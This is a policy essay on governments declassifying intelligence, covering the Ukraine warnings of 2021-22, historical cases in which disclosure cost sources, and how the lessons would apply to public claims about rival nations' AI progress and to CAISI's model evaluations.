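The White House held its trial run on 3 December. Its staff found commercial satellite images of troops that American spy satellites had also photographed. They added details from the October briefing and gave the package to a Washington Post reporter. The newspaper reported that Russia was planning an offensive in early 2022 with an estimated 175,000 troops and up to 100 battalion tactical groups, which are self-contained units with their own armour and artillery. About 50 of the groups were already in place.

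Readers could confirm from the photographs that a large force was near the border, but they had to trust the agencies that Russia planned to double it and that Putin meant to use it. The forecast of growth was largely accurate. By Riemer's figures, Russia had fewer than 100,000 soldiers around Ukraine in November, about 140,000 in early February and 150,000 shortly before the invasion.

### Who chose the secrets

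White House officials and colleagues in other departments proposed what to release. The intelligence agencies then told them which items they could use, but refused to reveal how they had obtained the information. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Calabresi that the final decision rested with the intelligence professionals.

The White House later turned this into a routine. An official who wanted to publish something first asked Sullivan, who agreed about two-thirds of the time. The request then went to an office of fewer than ten people at ODNI, which settled the wording with the agency that had produced the intelligence. Officials had to state on the office's form where the intelligence came from, who would use it and why they wanted it declassified. White House staff learned to request single facts, maps and graphics instead of whole reports.

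Officials could request only judgments that the agencies held with high confidence. Calabresi presents this rule as a lesson from Iraq, where judgments held with low or medium confidence had proved false. But the agencies had held their central false judgment about Iraq's weapons with high confidence, so the rule would have allowed it.

The administration also adopted eight principles for releases that support diplomacy. As Jones lists them, a release should serve a defined policy objective, fit with other policy instruments, give priority to allies and add something to public sources. It should also be convincing, be easy to understand, justify the risk to sources and go through the usual clearance channels. None of the eight requires officials to include evidence against their case. The agencies could block an item that was false or would endanger a source, but nobody was responsible for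 checking whether the chosen items fairly represented the intelligence as a whole.

This gap did little harm over Ukraine, because most of the evidence pointed towards an invasion. It could do a great deal of harm when the evidence is mixed. In the earlier AI example, all four alarming reports might pass.

### The claims of January and February

After December, the releases shifted from Russian troops to Russian plots. Officials said Russia intended to stage an attack on its own side and blame Ukraine (a false-flag operation), and that it was choosing politicians to run Ukraine after an invasion.

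| Date, 2022 | Claim | Evidence published | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Russia had operatives ready to stage an attack in eastern Ukraine | None | Suspicious incidents there in February |
| 20 January | Russian intelligence was recruiting Ukrainian officials for a takeover | Four names | Kyiv held out, so no takeover |
| 22 January | Britain: Moscow wanted to install a friendly leader in Kyiv | Names only | The same |
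| 28 January | Russia was moving blood supplies and building field hospitals near Ukraine | None | The invasion |
| 3 February | Russia planned a fake video of a Ukrainian atrocity, with corpses and actors | None | No film fully matching this is known |
| 13 February | Putin would give the order to invade on 16 February | None | The invasion began on 24 February |

The British Foreign Office named Yevhen Murayev, a former Ukrainian member of parliament, as a possible leader of the new government. He ridiculed the idea, pointing out that Russia had banned him from entering. The invasion made such a plot more believable, but Kyiv did not fall, so nobody saw whether Moscow would have installed him.

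In *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, Dylan and Maguire (2022) distinguish raw intelligence and finished assessments from statements that only draw on them. Apart from satellite images and confidential briefings for trusted journalists, most American and British releases before the invasion were statements, which helps to explain why the evidence column is so empty. The two governments published more raw and finished material only after the war began.

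When Ned Price, the State Department spokesman, described the planned video on 3 February, Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked him for evidence. Price repeated the allegation, and the exchange spread widely online. ABC 17 News' *The West is a player in the Ukraine information war* pointed out that Britain had also declined to publish the intelligence behind its claim about Kyiv, and warned that a democracy takes a risk when it asks a sceptical public to accept unpublished evidence. Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency* recalls a precedent besides Iraq, the allegation that Yugoslavia had a plan for ethnic cleansing in Kosovo called "Operation Horseshoe", which later turned out to be largely unfounded.

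The campaign's clearest failed prediction was that Russia would invade on 16 February. An unnamed American official gave the date three days ahead, and when it passed without an attack, Russia announced that it was withdrawing troops. American and British intelligence replied that the force was still growing. Washington moved from single dates to ranges and then stopped giving dates, partly because repeated false alarms would have led people to ignore later warnings. The official may have accurately reported a plan that Putin then changed, but few people would have believed that if he had postponed the attack until the summer.

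### Deterring Russia

Officials hoped that publicity would help prevent the war, and Price said the aim was to dissuade Russia. Eric Green, then the senior White House official for Russia, told Calabresi that Burns's private warning was meant to convince Moscow that it could not achieve surprise. Neither the private warning nor the public campaign prevented the invasion.

Riemer doubts that deterrence was the aim. He argues that a government that intended to fight for Ukraine would have protected its best sources for use in the war, so the decision to publish was itself a sign that the West would not fight. This is a good explanation of why Washington could risk revealing so much, but a less convincing account of what officials wanted, since they said at the time that they were trying to avert an invasion.

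Jones thinks critics who blame the disclosures for failing to deter Putin expect too much of them. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight, and Putin believed his army would win quickly and Russia could survive sanctions. The disclosures changed none of this. Putin, like Khrushchev in 1961, learned how much the Americans knew about him but nothing new about his own forces.

Others have argued that the warnings made matters worse by leaving Putin no way to back down. Zelensky and his advisers worried that the American predictions might help start a war. Riemer responds by considering two cases. If Putin was bluffing to win concessions, the warnings made his threat more credible, which he could have used to bargain. If he had already decided to invade, embarrassment was unlikely to stop him, though exposure may have led him to attack sooner. Putin never made a serious attempt to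 trade withdrawal for a modest concession, which favours the second case, but nobody outside his circle knows when he made the final decision.

The White House has since tried the same method elsewhere. In September 2023 it revealed that Serbia was massing tanks and artillery near Kosovo, and Serbian troops began to pull back within days. European governments were also pressing Serbia, and Britain announced it was sending more soldiers to Kosovo, where NATO already had a force. The release was therefore only one of several pressures, and unlike the Ukraine releases, it was accompanied by a troop deployment. Jon Finer, Sullivan's deputy, credited other releases with deterring Russian arms deals with China and Iran. But he was judging his own programme, and months of similar releases failed to stop North Korea from arming Russia.

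### Disrupting the pretexts

Exposure was more likely to work against staged attacks, because they depend on surprise. The think tank RAND uses "prebunk" for this tactic of rebutting a falsehood before anyone has told it.

Russia and its allies still tried to create a pretext for invasion. On 18 February an explosion shook separatist-held Donetsk in eastern Ukraine, and its pro-Russian leaders called for Moscow's help. Calabresi writes that the episode gave Russia no diplomatic cover after the White House briefings. Outside experts who later studied a separatist video of a supposed roadside bombing concluded that at least one of the bodies had already been autopsied. This fits the American warning about corpses, although the video was much cruder than the production Price had described.

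According to Riemer, exposure seems to have made Russia cancel or change its covert operations. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it, because the predicted operation would also not appear if the warning had been mistaken. A government that is often wrong about plots could therefore claim to have prevented many of them.

Officials also say that the disclosures delayed the invasion. "We know it bought at least a week," said John Kirby, then the Pentagon's spokesman. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, believed that Russia had held off only because the United States called Putin out in public. Jones accepts the delay and attributes it to the distrust that the leaks spread in Moscow. American officials told CNN that they had intercepted Russian officers worrying about the exposure of their plans, but did not publish the intercepts. The evidence for the delay and its cause therefore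 comes mainly from people who ran or defended the campaign.

The Winter Olympics in Beijing may also explain the timing. Dylan and Maguire recall that Western spokespeople expected Putin to wait until the Games were over, so as not to spoil them for China's leader, Xi Jinping. Journalists also heard of a Western intelligence report that China had asked Russia to wait. The Games ended on 20 February, and Russia invaded four days later. If the report was right, China's request may explain the week's delay that Kirby credits to the White House.

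### Uniting allies

French and German officials had reasonable grounds for doubt. At Haines's briefing in Brussels, they asked why Russia would invade and argued that the force on the border was too small to occupy Ukraine. Other allies thought the build-up was an exercise or an attempt at intimidation. Some feared that a strong NATO response would provoke the attack the Americans were predicting, and pointed out that even Ukraine had doubts. Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states accepted the American assessment. The sceptics asked for more proof and received some, but the Americans held back most of the raw intelligence to protect their sources.

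After about a month of briefings, the two camps agreed to start planning in case the Americans were right, though each kept its own view of the intelligence. This compromise was probably the campaign's most useful achievement, since it gave governments a head start without requiring them to change their minds. But it came mostly from closed meetings, and most of the allies' planning might have gone ahead even if the Washington Post had not published the intelligence.

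The public releases may have helped later, when governments needed voters to accept painful sanctions. Riemer considers Western unity one of the campaign's greatest successes, because the steady warnings had cast Putin as the aggressor before he could give his own version. Burns later said that the credibility of American intelligence helped hold the alliance together. Still, the invasion itself would have made Putin look like the aggressor even without the disclosures. The disclosures made the response faster, though no one has measured by how much.

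### Persuading Kyiv

Zelensky remained sceptical for months. When Blinken warned him in early November, he found the information too vague and asked why the Americans had not sent better weapons if they believed it. He also had more to lose from publicity than they did, because talk of war could cause an economic panic and mobilising the army might let Putin claim that Ukraine was the aggressor. His officials disagreed with each other. The head of military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, said publicly on 20 November that Russia would attack in January or February.

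Details shared privately were more useful to Ukraine than public warnings. Publishing them would have shown Moscow what to change in its plans. In January Burns went to Kyiv and told Zelensky that Russia planned to seize Hostomel airport, near the capital, and fly in troops. Russia tried this on the first day of the war, and Jones writes that American intelligence helped the Ukrainians repel the assault. On 22 February, when the Ukrainian foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, was visiting the State Department, American officials cleared an urgent warning for him in 15 minutes. Kuleba said that he learned which Russian units would attack, what their targets were and in what order they would move.

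### What experiments say about the public

The White House said the December story changed the public conversation about a possible invasion, but that is an impression. Few researchers have tested how people react when a government releases intelligence, and nobody appears to have run an experiment on the Ukraine warnings before the invasion proved them right.

The closest evidence comes from *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014), which reports three experiments on how secrecy affects people's judgment of information about American foreign policy. In one, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information. In another, participants rated documents supposedly from the State Department and the National Security Council as higher quality if they were secret. The researchers wrote in The New York Times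 that people rate identical information as more accurate and reliable when it is labelled secret.

A spokesman who announces newly declassified intelligence may benefit from the same habit, but the experiments compared secret documents with public ones, and a released document is no longer secret. The experiments also did not test whether the "secret" label sways people who remember past intelligence mistakes, and those memories were the obstacle in 2022.

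Visible redactions can also affect what readers believe. In two other experiments, people who read a document with apparent redactions believed a well-known conspiracy theory more than people who read the same text without them. The Ukraine releases mostly avoided this problem because they were newly written statements with no blacked-out lines, but that also meant readers had no visible sign of how much was missing.

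Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian (2026), in *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions*, ran two surveys about the war, one on the day of the invasion and another in February 2024. In both, they chose at random who saw Russia's false justifications and who saw American politicians' corrections. Random assignment is the right way to separate the effect of a correction from the opinions people already held. But the participants answered after the attack had begun, and it is harder for a government to persuade people of something that has not happened yet.

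Outside confirmation may help with that. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) argues that companies with their own satellites give the public another way to verify what governments say. Teaching slides on MIT OpenCourseWare make the same argument and add that a company's disclosure can influence opinion as much as a government's. If so, the photographs in the December package may have persuaded readers more than the secrets alongside them did.

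The public's existing trust in intelligence agencies also matters. *2023-2024 Survey of Public Attitudes on US Intelligence*, by Slick, Nguyen and Busby, found that most Americans considered their intelligence agencies vital and effective, but that opinions depended heavily on party. The polls cannot show whether the Ukraine disclosures raised or lowered trust, because they did not compare people who had seen the releases with people who had not.

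### Why a warning about AI would be harder to check

Anyone who doubted the troop build-up could check public sources. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, wrote that the public had never had so much reliable open reporting on Russian military activity, which came from commercial satellites, mobile phones and social media. The satellite photographs showed what the government said they showed. This confirmation was not wholly independent, because American officials said they had helped to coordinate the release of commercial images, according to Breaking Defense's *How US intel worked with commercial satellite firms to reveal Ukraine info* (2022). Public access to such images can also be restricted. During the 2026 conflict with Iran, the satellite company Planet Labs first delayed its images of the region and then, after a request from the US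 government, withheld images of some areas altogether, as CSIS's *Responding to OSINT* describes.

A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the AI model a rival is training inside it. Until the developer releases the model, readers would have only the government's word for a published claim about its abilities, as they did for the claim about the fake video.

The Ukraine warning could also be checked by a set date. American officials predicted that Russia would attack in early 2022, and it invaded 83 days after the Washington Post story. If the troops had gone home that spring, everyone would have known that the forecast was wrong. A statement that a rival "is close to overtaking us in AI" has no date by which it must come true. Even a forecast with a date may go unresolved, because the rival can keep its best model secret for as long as it likes.

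American analysts also faced an easier question in Ukraine than they would with AI. They correctly judged that Putin intended to invade, but badly misjudged what his army could do. Many expected Kyiv to fall within days, and the agencies later reviewed why they had overrated the Russians and underrated the Ukrainians. The French and Germans saw that the invading force was too small for the task, but wrongly concluded that Putin would see this too and not invade. Estimating a rival's AI progress mostly means judging capability, which American intelligence got wrong in Ukraine even though it could photograph the tanks.

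Publishing intelligence on a rival's AI progress would also have a different political effect. Exposing Russia's plans helped unite the allies because an invasion is a crime with an obvious culprit. Training a powerful model is usually legal, and the governments publishing the intelligence encourage their own companies to do it. News of a rival's breakthrough might impress allies or even win the rival customers. Disclosing a theft or chip smuggling would be closer to the Ukraine case because it would accuse someone of breaking a rule.

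Some of the method could still work for AI. The December release paired a secret judgment with evidence that the public could examine, and a government could likewise publish its tests of the rival's released models beside any claim about the next one. It could also make its forecasts specific enough to be proven wrong, for example by predicting that a named company will release a model above a certain score on a public test by June. If publishing a forecast in advance would endanger a source, officials could give the dated forecast to a legislative committee in secret and release it after June, whether or not it proved right. After several such forecasts, the public could judge the next warning by the government's record.

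## What publication has cost intelligence agencies

In 2021–22 American officials mostly released newly written statements instead of original reports, partly to protect their sources. But Jones warns that every disclosure still identifies a person or organisation that an agency is watching, so the rival can tighten its security there. The Cipher Brief's *The Slippery Slope of Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine* added that Russia might change its behaviour and become harder to understand. Officials have not publicly documented losing any source because of the Ukraine disclosures, so either the precautions worked or the losses are still secret. Older cases show more clearly how losses happen, although people disagree about how much the disclosures were to blame.

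### Baldwin reads out the telegrams

On 12 May 1927 police raided the London offices of Arcos, a Soviet trading company, and the Soviet trade delegation. They were looking for a missing confidential document but did not find it. Twelve days later the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told the House of Commons he meant to break off relations with Moscow anyway, according to Hansard (1927), the record of its debates. The police had found secret address lists and letters to Communist organisations, but MPs laughed at some of the lurid details. To prove that Soviet diplomats were involved too, Baldwin read out telegrams they had exchanged with Moscow in cipher.

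One telegram, dated 12 November 1926, told a Soviet agent in China, Mikhail Borodin, to take his orders directly from Moscow, though Soviet officials had denied that he did. In another, of 13 April 1927, the Soviet chargé d'affaires in London suggested suspending the postal delivery of certain documents in case of a raid. Since Baldwin gave the dates and addressees, Moscow could find its own copies and see which ciphers had been broken. He also broke off while reading one telegram to say "there is one word missing", a gap that suggested codebreaking rather than a stolen copy.

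David Lloyd George, a former prime minister, then asked for the full documents, including their headings, and Baldwin agreed to print them. The request was as reasonable as the one Matt Lee made to Ned Price in 2022, but granting it gave Moscow even more information. The University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* calls the publication of the telegrams "counter-productive" because the Soviets changed their method of encryption.

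British officials had leaked such secrets before. McKay (1997) writes in *British SIGINT and the Bear, 1919-1941* that the codebreakers had kept reading Soviet traffic despite those leaks and the countermeasures that followed. This time Moscow switched to one-time pads, which are sheets of random digits. A clerk turns the message into numbers and adds the pad's digits to them without carrying, so a message of 47 and a pad of 95 give 32. If the clerk uses each sheet only once, a codebreaker who intercepts 32 cannot tell which of the hundred possible two-digit messages it hides.

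McKay dates the loss of Soviet diplomatic traffic to 1927, but Tiltman, one of the codebreakers, remembered a slower change. In *Experiences 1920-1939*, he recalled that his section in India worked mainly on messages between Moscow and its posts in Kabul and Tashkent. The section kept recovering Soviet code books until the summer of 1928, more than a year after Baldwin's statement. After the Soviets switched to one-time pads, it could read almost nothing.

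The pads also had a weakness. As Light Blue Touchpaper's *The two-time pad* (2018) points out, the Soviets allowed clerks to use each one twice. Suppose a clerk also enciphers 17 with the pad 95, which gives 02. Subtracting 02 from 32 without borrowing gives 30, which is also the difference between the original messages, 47 and 17. The pad cancels out, so a codebreaker who guesses one message can work out the other. On Tiltman's pads the second use ran backwards, which made this harder. McKay notes that Tiltman spotted features that might have revealed the reuse, but nobody followed them up. The British agency then had only about 100 staff.

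The loss mattered most between 1939 and 1941, when Stalin had a pact with Hitler. Britain could read Soviet weather reports, some naval signals and about a quarter of some 4,000 army and police messages, but the official history quoted by McKay found nothing of strategic importance in them. Baldwin probably brought forward a change that was coming anyway, though nobody can say by how many years. Soviet naval and army ciphers also became harder to break around 1931, which suggests that Moscow was improving its security generally. The loss was also only partial, because from 1930 Tiltman could read messages from the Comintern, the Moscow-run organisation of foreign Communist parties.

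Another disclosure reached Berlin that same spring. NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960) describes how a retired British admiral let an American lawyer copy 264 German messages that British codebreakers had read during the First World War. The lawyer, who was suing Germany over wartime sabotage, gave the copies to the German government. Within weeks the German army and foreign ministry began urgent work on better ciphers, including a stronger version of the Enigma machine. German traffic showed no sign of this work at the time, and the harm appeared only years later, when many important networks proved unreadable.

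The admiral apparently had no permission, so this was a leak rather than a decision to publish. The study argues for secrecy and probably overstates the harm the lawsuit did, since the German navy had started using Enigma in 1926. But it does show that arguments about harm are hard to settle because a rival that learns something from a disclosure has good reason to hide it.

### The photograph shown in New Delhi

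In late 1995 American satellites photographed activity at Pokhran, India's nuclear test site. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a photograph to the prime minister's principal secretary and warned that a test would backfire on India (Burr 2013, citing declassified documents). The State Department wanted to say nothing in public, but The New York Times broke the story on 15 December, while Wisner was travelling (Live History India, *India's Nuclear Journey*).

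India did not test that winter, though the photograph may not be the reason. By January the State Department's intelligence bureau thought that the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, had let his scientists prepare for a test without authorising one, and Burr writes that this is what happened.

India's new government surprised Washington by testing nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* reports wide agreement, even among senior intelligence officials, that failing to foresee the tests was a major lapse. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, traces the lapse to the 1995 meeting, where he says India learned what American analysts looked for. The precautions he describes match the signs that Burr's documents show analysts following.

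| What analysts watched in 1995 | What India did in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Instrument cables | Covered them with sand and native plants |
| Trucks and equipment | Worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual place by dawn |
| Many people at a drill site | Sent scientists in small groups, dressed in army fatigues |

India also hid the shafts under netting and gave them codenames such as "White House". At a missile range more than a thousand miles away, it made preparations for a small air-defence missile look like those for a longer-range one, which reportedly drew the satellites away from Pokhran.

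India may not have learned all this from the photograph, even though the match is good. Anyone hiding a nuclear test would think of covering the cables, and India could not have got the idea for radio codenames from a photograph. Burr says India had also learned from episodes other than the one in 1995. The Week (2018) notes that anyone can compute when a satellite will pass over a region, so India could have timed its work without American help. Anyone could also have learned from the newspaper story that satellites were watching the site.

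The Americans made mistakes of their own. Diamond (1998) reported in *India able to evade satellites* that the first clear signs appeared late on the night before the tests, when none of the imagery analysts for India were on alert. They had relaxed because recent pictures showed nothing unusual, so the concealment had worked on them too. Federation of American Scientists (1998) argued that analysts should have expected both a test and an effort to hide it. They had good reason to, since Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who became prime minister in 1998, had asked Wisner in August 1996 what would happen if India started underground tests.

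The United States had also failed to predict India's first test in May 1974, two decades before Wisner disclosed the photograph. The historian Jeffrey Richelson, quoted by DNA India, blamed both failures partly on a lack of American attention and partly on Indian secrecy. The 1995 meeting probably helped India hide its vehicles and equipment, but better-prepared analysts might still have detected the later test in advance.

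### Chinese databases close to foreigners

Researchers who use only public records can lose their sources too. In June 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Silicon Twist*, a study that identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's purchase records, nearly all designed by American companies. Such research often combines purchase notices with company registers, to find out who owns a supplier, and with academic papers, to find out who works with whom.

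Over the following year, foreigners lost access to much of this material. Wind, a financial data service, stopped renewing some overseas subscriptions, and parts of the company database Qichacha became unavailable outside China. From 1 April 2023, the academic database CNKI cut many foreign universities off from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. That May, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed people in reporting that American think-tank reports, including some from CSET, had partly prompted the restrictions.

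The American reports probably hastened a closure that was already under way, or influenced which databases closed first. China's internet regulator had begun a security review of CNKI in June 2022, and CNKI told its customers that it was complying with rules on data exports that had taken effect that September. Beijing was also withholding information unrelated to chips or the military. In August 2023, for example, it stopped publishing youth unemployment figures after they reached a record high.

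Restricting a database mainly hurts the universities, journalists and companies that could check what a government says about Chinese AI, because they usually cannot get in covertly, as an intelligence agency often can.

### What each kind of AI evidence would give away

Human sources are the easiest to endanger. Suppose an engineer in a rival's laboratory tells an agency how well an unreleased model scored on an internal test. If twelve people knew the score, publishing it gives the rival's security officers twelve suspects. Publishing several facts that each look harmless can narrow the list even further. In a laboratory of 1,000 people, perhaps 200 know the score, 100 know how many chips the developers used and 50 know when training finished. If these groups overlap only by chance, about one person knows all three facts (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05). In practice, senior staff know most things,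 so the list would be longer, but still short enough to investigate.

A laboratory can also identify a source by giving each employee a slightly different version of the same report and checking which version an agency publishes. Ten figures with two versions each are enough to tell 1,024 people apart. An agency can reduce this risk by rounding the numbers, waiting several months or publishing only what many people know.

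A government can sometimes protect a human source by making its case with other evidence. Harrington recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy released U-2 photographs but kept quiet about Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West. Moscow already knew about the U-2, so the photographs gave away little. The Soviet Union executed Penkovsky the following year, but had arrested him before the Americans displayed the photographs at the United Nations.

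The main danger in publishing intelligence from intercepted messages is quoting them, as Baldwin did with the Soviet telegrams. The people in the conversation know which app, device or telephone line they used, so a quote tells them which one was intercepted. A paraphrase hides the source better, unless only one message ever contained the fact. Moscow took until 1928 to get its one-time pads to Kabul, but an AI company can move its staff to another messaging service in an afternoon.

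Evidence of chip smuggling may come from shipping papers, bank transfers, invoices or the chips' serial numbers. Publishing a serial number could let smugglers identify the dealer who reported it. Naming a front company makes it useless to the smugglers, which may be worthwhile if the aim is to close the route, and prosecutors routinely name such companies in indictments. But the agency may have been using that company's shipments to estimate how much compute the rival had. The smugglers will set up another company, which the agency will have to find. Publishing a yearly total would expose less than publishing the names.

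An image of a data centre can reveal which satellite took it. In August 2019 President Trump posted a sharp photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site, and amateur satellite trackers soon matched it to a secret American satellite from the shadows and viewing angle. A government can avoid this by publishing a commercial image of the same building. It should still be careful about explaining its analysis. Analysts can estimate a data centre's power use from its cooling equipment, and a rival that knows this can cover the equipment or install more than it needs. Clark advises analysts to treat any method the other side understands as a possible channel for deception.

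Governments lose almost nothing by publishing test results for open-weight models, as American officials have done with Chinese models. The rival learns nothing about spies or intercepts, since the testers needed none, and it cannot take back the copies it has released. But if a government publishes its test questions, developers can train the next model on them, so the government should keep some private. Testing through a company's own online service is slightly riskier, because the company can see the questions and may identify the account.

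### Losses that involve no source

A rival can also learn from a report what the agency has missed. If the rival has three secret training sites and the report describes only two, its officials know to use the third for their most sensitive work. They may also infer from a low confidence rating that their secrecy is working. This conflicts with the advice to publish doubts, though a government can describe the limits of its evidence in general terms without listing what it has found. In Dye's model, an agency's silence is ambiguous, which also protects the agency from its rivals. A law requiring a complete public list would remove that protection.

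Publication also informs countries and companies that have no part in the dispute. According to the NSA study, Britain kept its codebreaking secret after the First World War because it did not want to start a race for better ciphers or disclose which kinds of code it could solve. In AI, knowing that something is possible can save a competitor months of doubt. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, but hid most of the reasoning. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that worked in a similar way. DeepSeek may already have been working on this approach, but OpenAI had shown that it could work.

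If a government announced that a rival had trained a frontier model with a tenth of the usual compute, every developer would learn that this could be done. That would do little harm if the rival was about to announce it anyway. Revealing that a rival's model had a dangerous ability that few developers were pursuing, such as designing a new pathogen, would do much more harm.

Analysts may also write more cautiously if they expect the public to read their work. Harrington expects politicians to blame the agencies when a published judgment proves wrong, which gives analysts a reason to hedge. Suppose an analyst believes an event has an 85 percent chance but writes 60 percent to be safe. Forecasters measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared error, so lower is better. If 85 percent is the right probability, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.13 and the cautious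 one 0.19, and ministers would be making decisions with the less accurate forecast.

Nobody appears to have measured whether publication has this effect. An agency could find out by comparing its forecasts from before and after it began to publish. Treverton advises analysts to write as if their judgments will become public, and doing so might even improve their work by making them define their terms. Harrington describes a less visible danger, that agencies afraid of disclosure might stop sharing sensitive reports with the middle-ranking officials who do much of the policy work.

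### The case that agencies exaggerate

Critics reply that agencies classify far too much and that the harm they warn of seldom occurs. Some of the best evidence comes from officials. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that as much as half of classified information might be overclassified. Erwin Griswold argued the government's case in 1971 when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

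The intelligence budget is a rare case where an agency's prediction of harm from disclosure could be clearly tested. In 1999 George Tenet, then CIA director, told a court that disclosing the total budget could damage national security. Congress required the agencies to publish it starting in 2007, and they have done so every year since without any known damage.

The cases in this section also support the critics. One of Burr's documents from 1995, classified secret, includes a joke that a satellite dish at the Indian test site would let the staff watch MTV. About 17 years later, the State Department still withheld more than 20 other documents from that file in full. The NSA did not approve the release of Tiltman's memoir until 2018, long after the Soviet Union collapsed and ninety years after he broke the last of the Soviet ciphers it describes from his work in India.

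But a file that contains a joke about MTV can also describe the cables that analysts were tracking, and that description could have helped India hide them. Haave's figure was an estimate, not the result of an audit, and it covered all kinds of secrets. Information from a person working in a rival's laboratory is much more likely to need protection than an old budget figure.

Officials also have an incentive to withhold even harmless information, since they risk very little by doing so and may lose their careers if they release something harmful. Ministers should therefore ask an agency that objects to a release which source it would endanger, what the rival could change in response, and how long the agency's access would last if nobody published. The agency will struggle to answer if the evidence comes from testing a model that anyone can download.

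## What governments now publish about foreign AI capabilities

Intelligence agencies publish a few general sentences a year about rivals' AI, while government laboratories publish detailed tests of models that rivals have already released. Nearly all official figures on foreign AI therefore describe models that anyone can examine.

### One paragraph on Chinese AI

American law requires the intelligence agencies to report every year on worldwide threats. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) covers Chinese AI mainly in one paragraph, which opens with the judgment that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's "most influential AI power by 2030".

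On the agencies' own scale, "almost certainly" means a 95 to 99 percent chance. The rating covers only whether the strategy exists, but a hurried reader could mistake the sentence for a forecast that China will lead by 2030. The judgment is also close to public knowledge, since the Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by that year. Influence also differs from capability, because a country could gain a lot of influence by giving away decent models for others to build on, without having the best one.

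In the rest of the paragraph, the agencies wrote that Chinese firms already led the world in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. They also judged that the Chinese army "probably" planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people. They named no company or model, although CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, recalls that DeepSeek's R1 model had briefly caused a sharp fall in American share prices two months earlier. They also did not estimate how far China was behind the United States. The paragraph includes no confidence level, dissenting view or explanation of the agencies' method.

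The agencies were more precise about chips, which are easier to count. They put China's share of the world's capacity for older logic chips at 39.3 percent and expected China to struggle to make advanced chips in volume without better machines. In the passage on COVID-19 they attributed one view to the CIA by name, so the format allows them to identify a particular agency's position.

ODNI published its *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* on 18 March 2026. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". This description ranks China but does not estimate the gap between China and the United States. Defense One also noted that the assessment omitted AI disinformation. Readers could not tell whether the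 analysts had changed their minds since 2025 or had other priorities. Similarly, the Pentagon did not tell readers of *Soviet Military Power* in 1986 that it had softened its laser claim.

Such general statements can still affect budgets. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, expected the 2026 assessment to put pressure on the government to reconsider its cuts to research funding. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee alongside the heads of the CIA, FBI and two other agencies (Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Senators can ask for detail at such hearings, though officials can refuse to discuss secrets in an open session. The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, most recently published in December 2025, also covers AI, but few outsiders can see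 what Chinese units have in service.

In June 2026, the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a rare public warning that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). "Months" sets no date after which anyone could call the warning wrong.

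Axios added that China and Japan had approached the American frontier in AI faster than intelligence agencies expected. If so, the agencies had underestimated a rival, and readers would need to know that to judge the agencies' next estimate. Readers learned it from a news site, without seeing the original forecast.

### Testing a model that anyone can download

Most official numbers come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows that the government has since renamed it. CAISI runs unclassified tests, including of adversaries' AI, and works with the intelligence agencies on methods. Its mandate also includes ensuring American dominance of international standards, so it is not neutral, and readers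 have good reason to examine its methods closely.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in September 2025, starting with DeepSeek. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the company's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the work "a groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

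CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new open-weight model, in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. The testers ran the model on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. They first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. Then they gave it nine tests in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

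To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model answers correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

This is the logistic rule from the race model, with a question in place of the rival. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, the 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93 percent chance.

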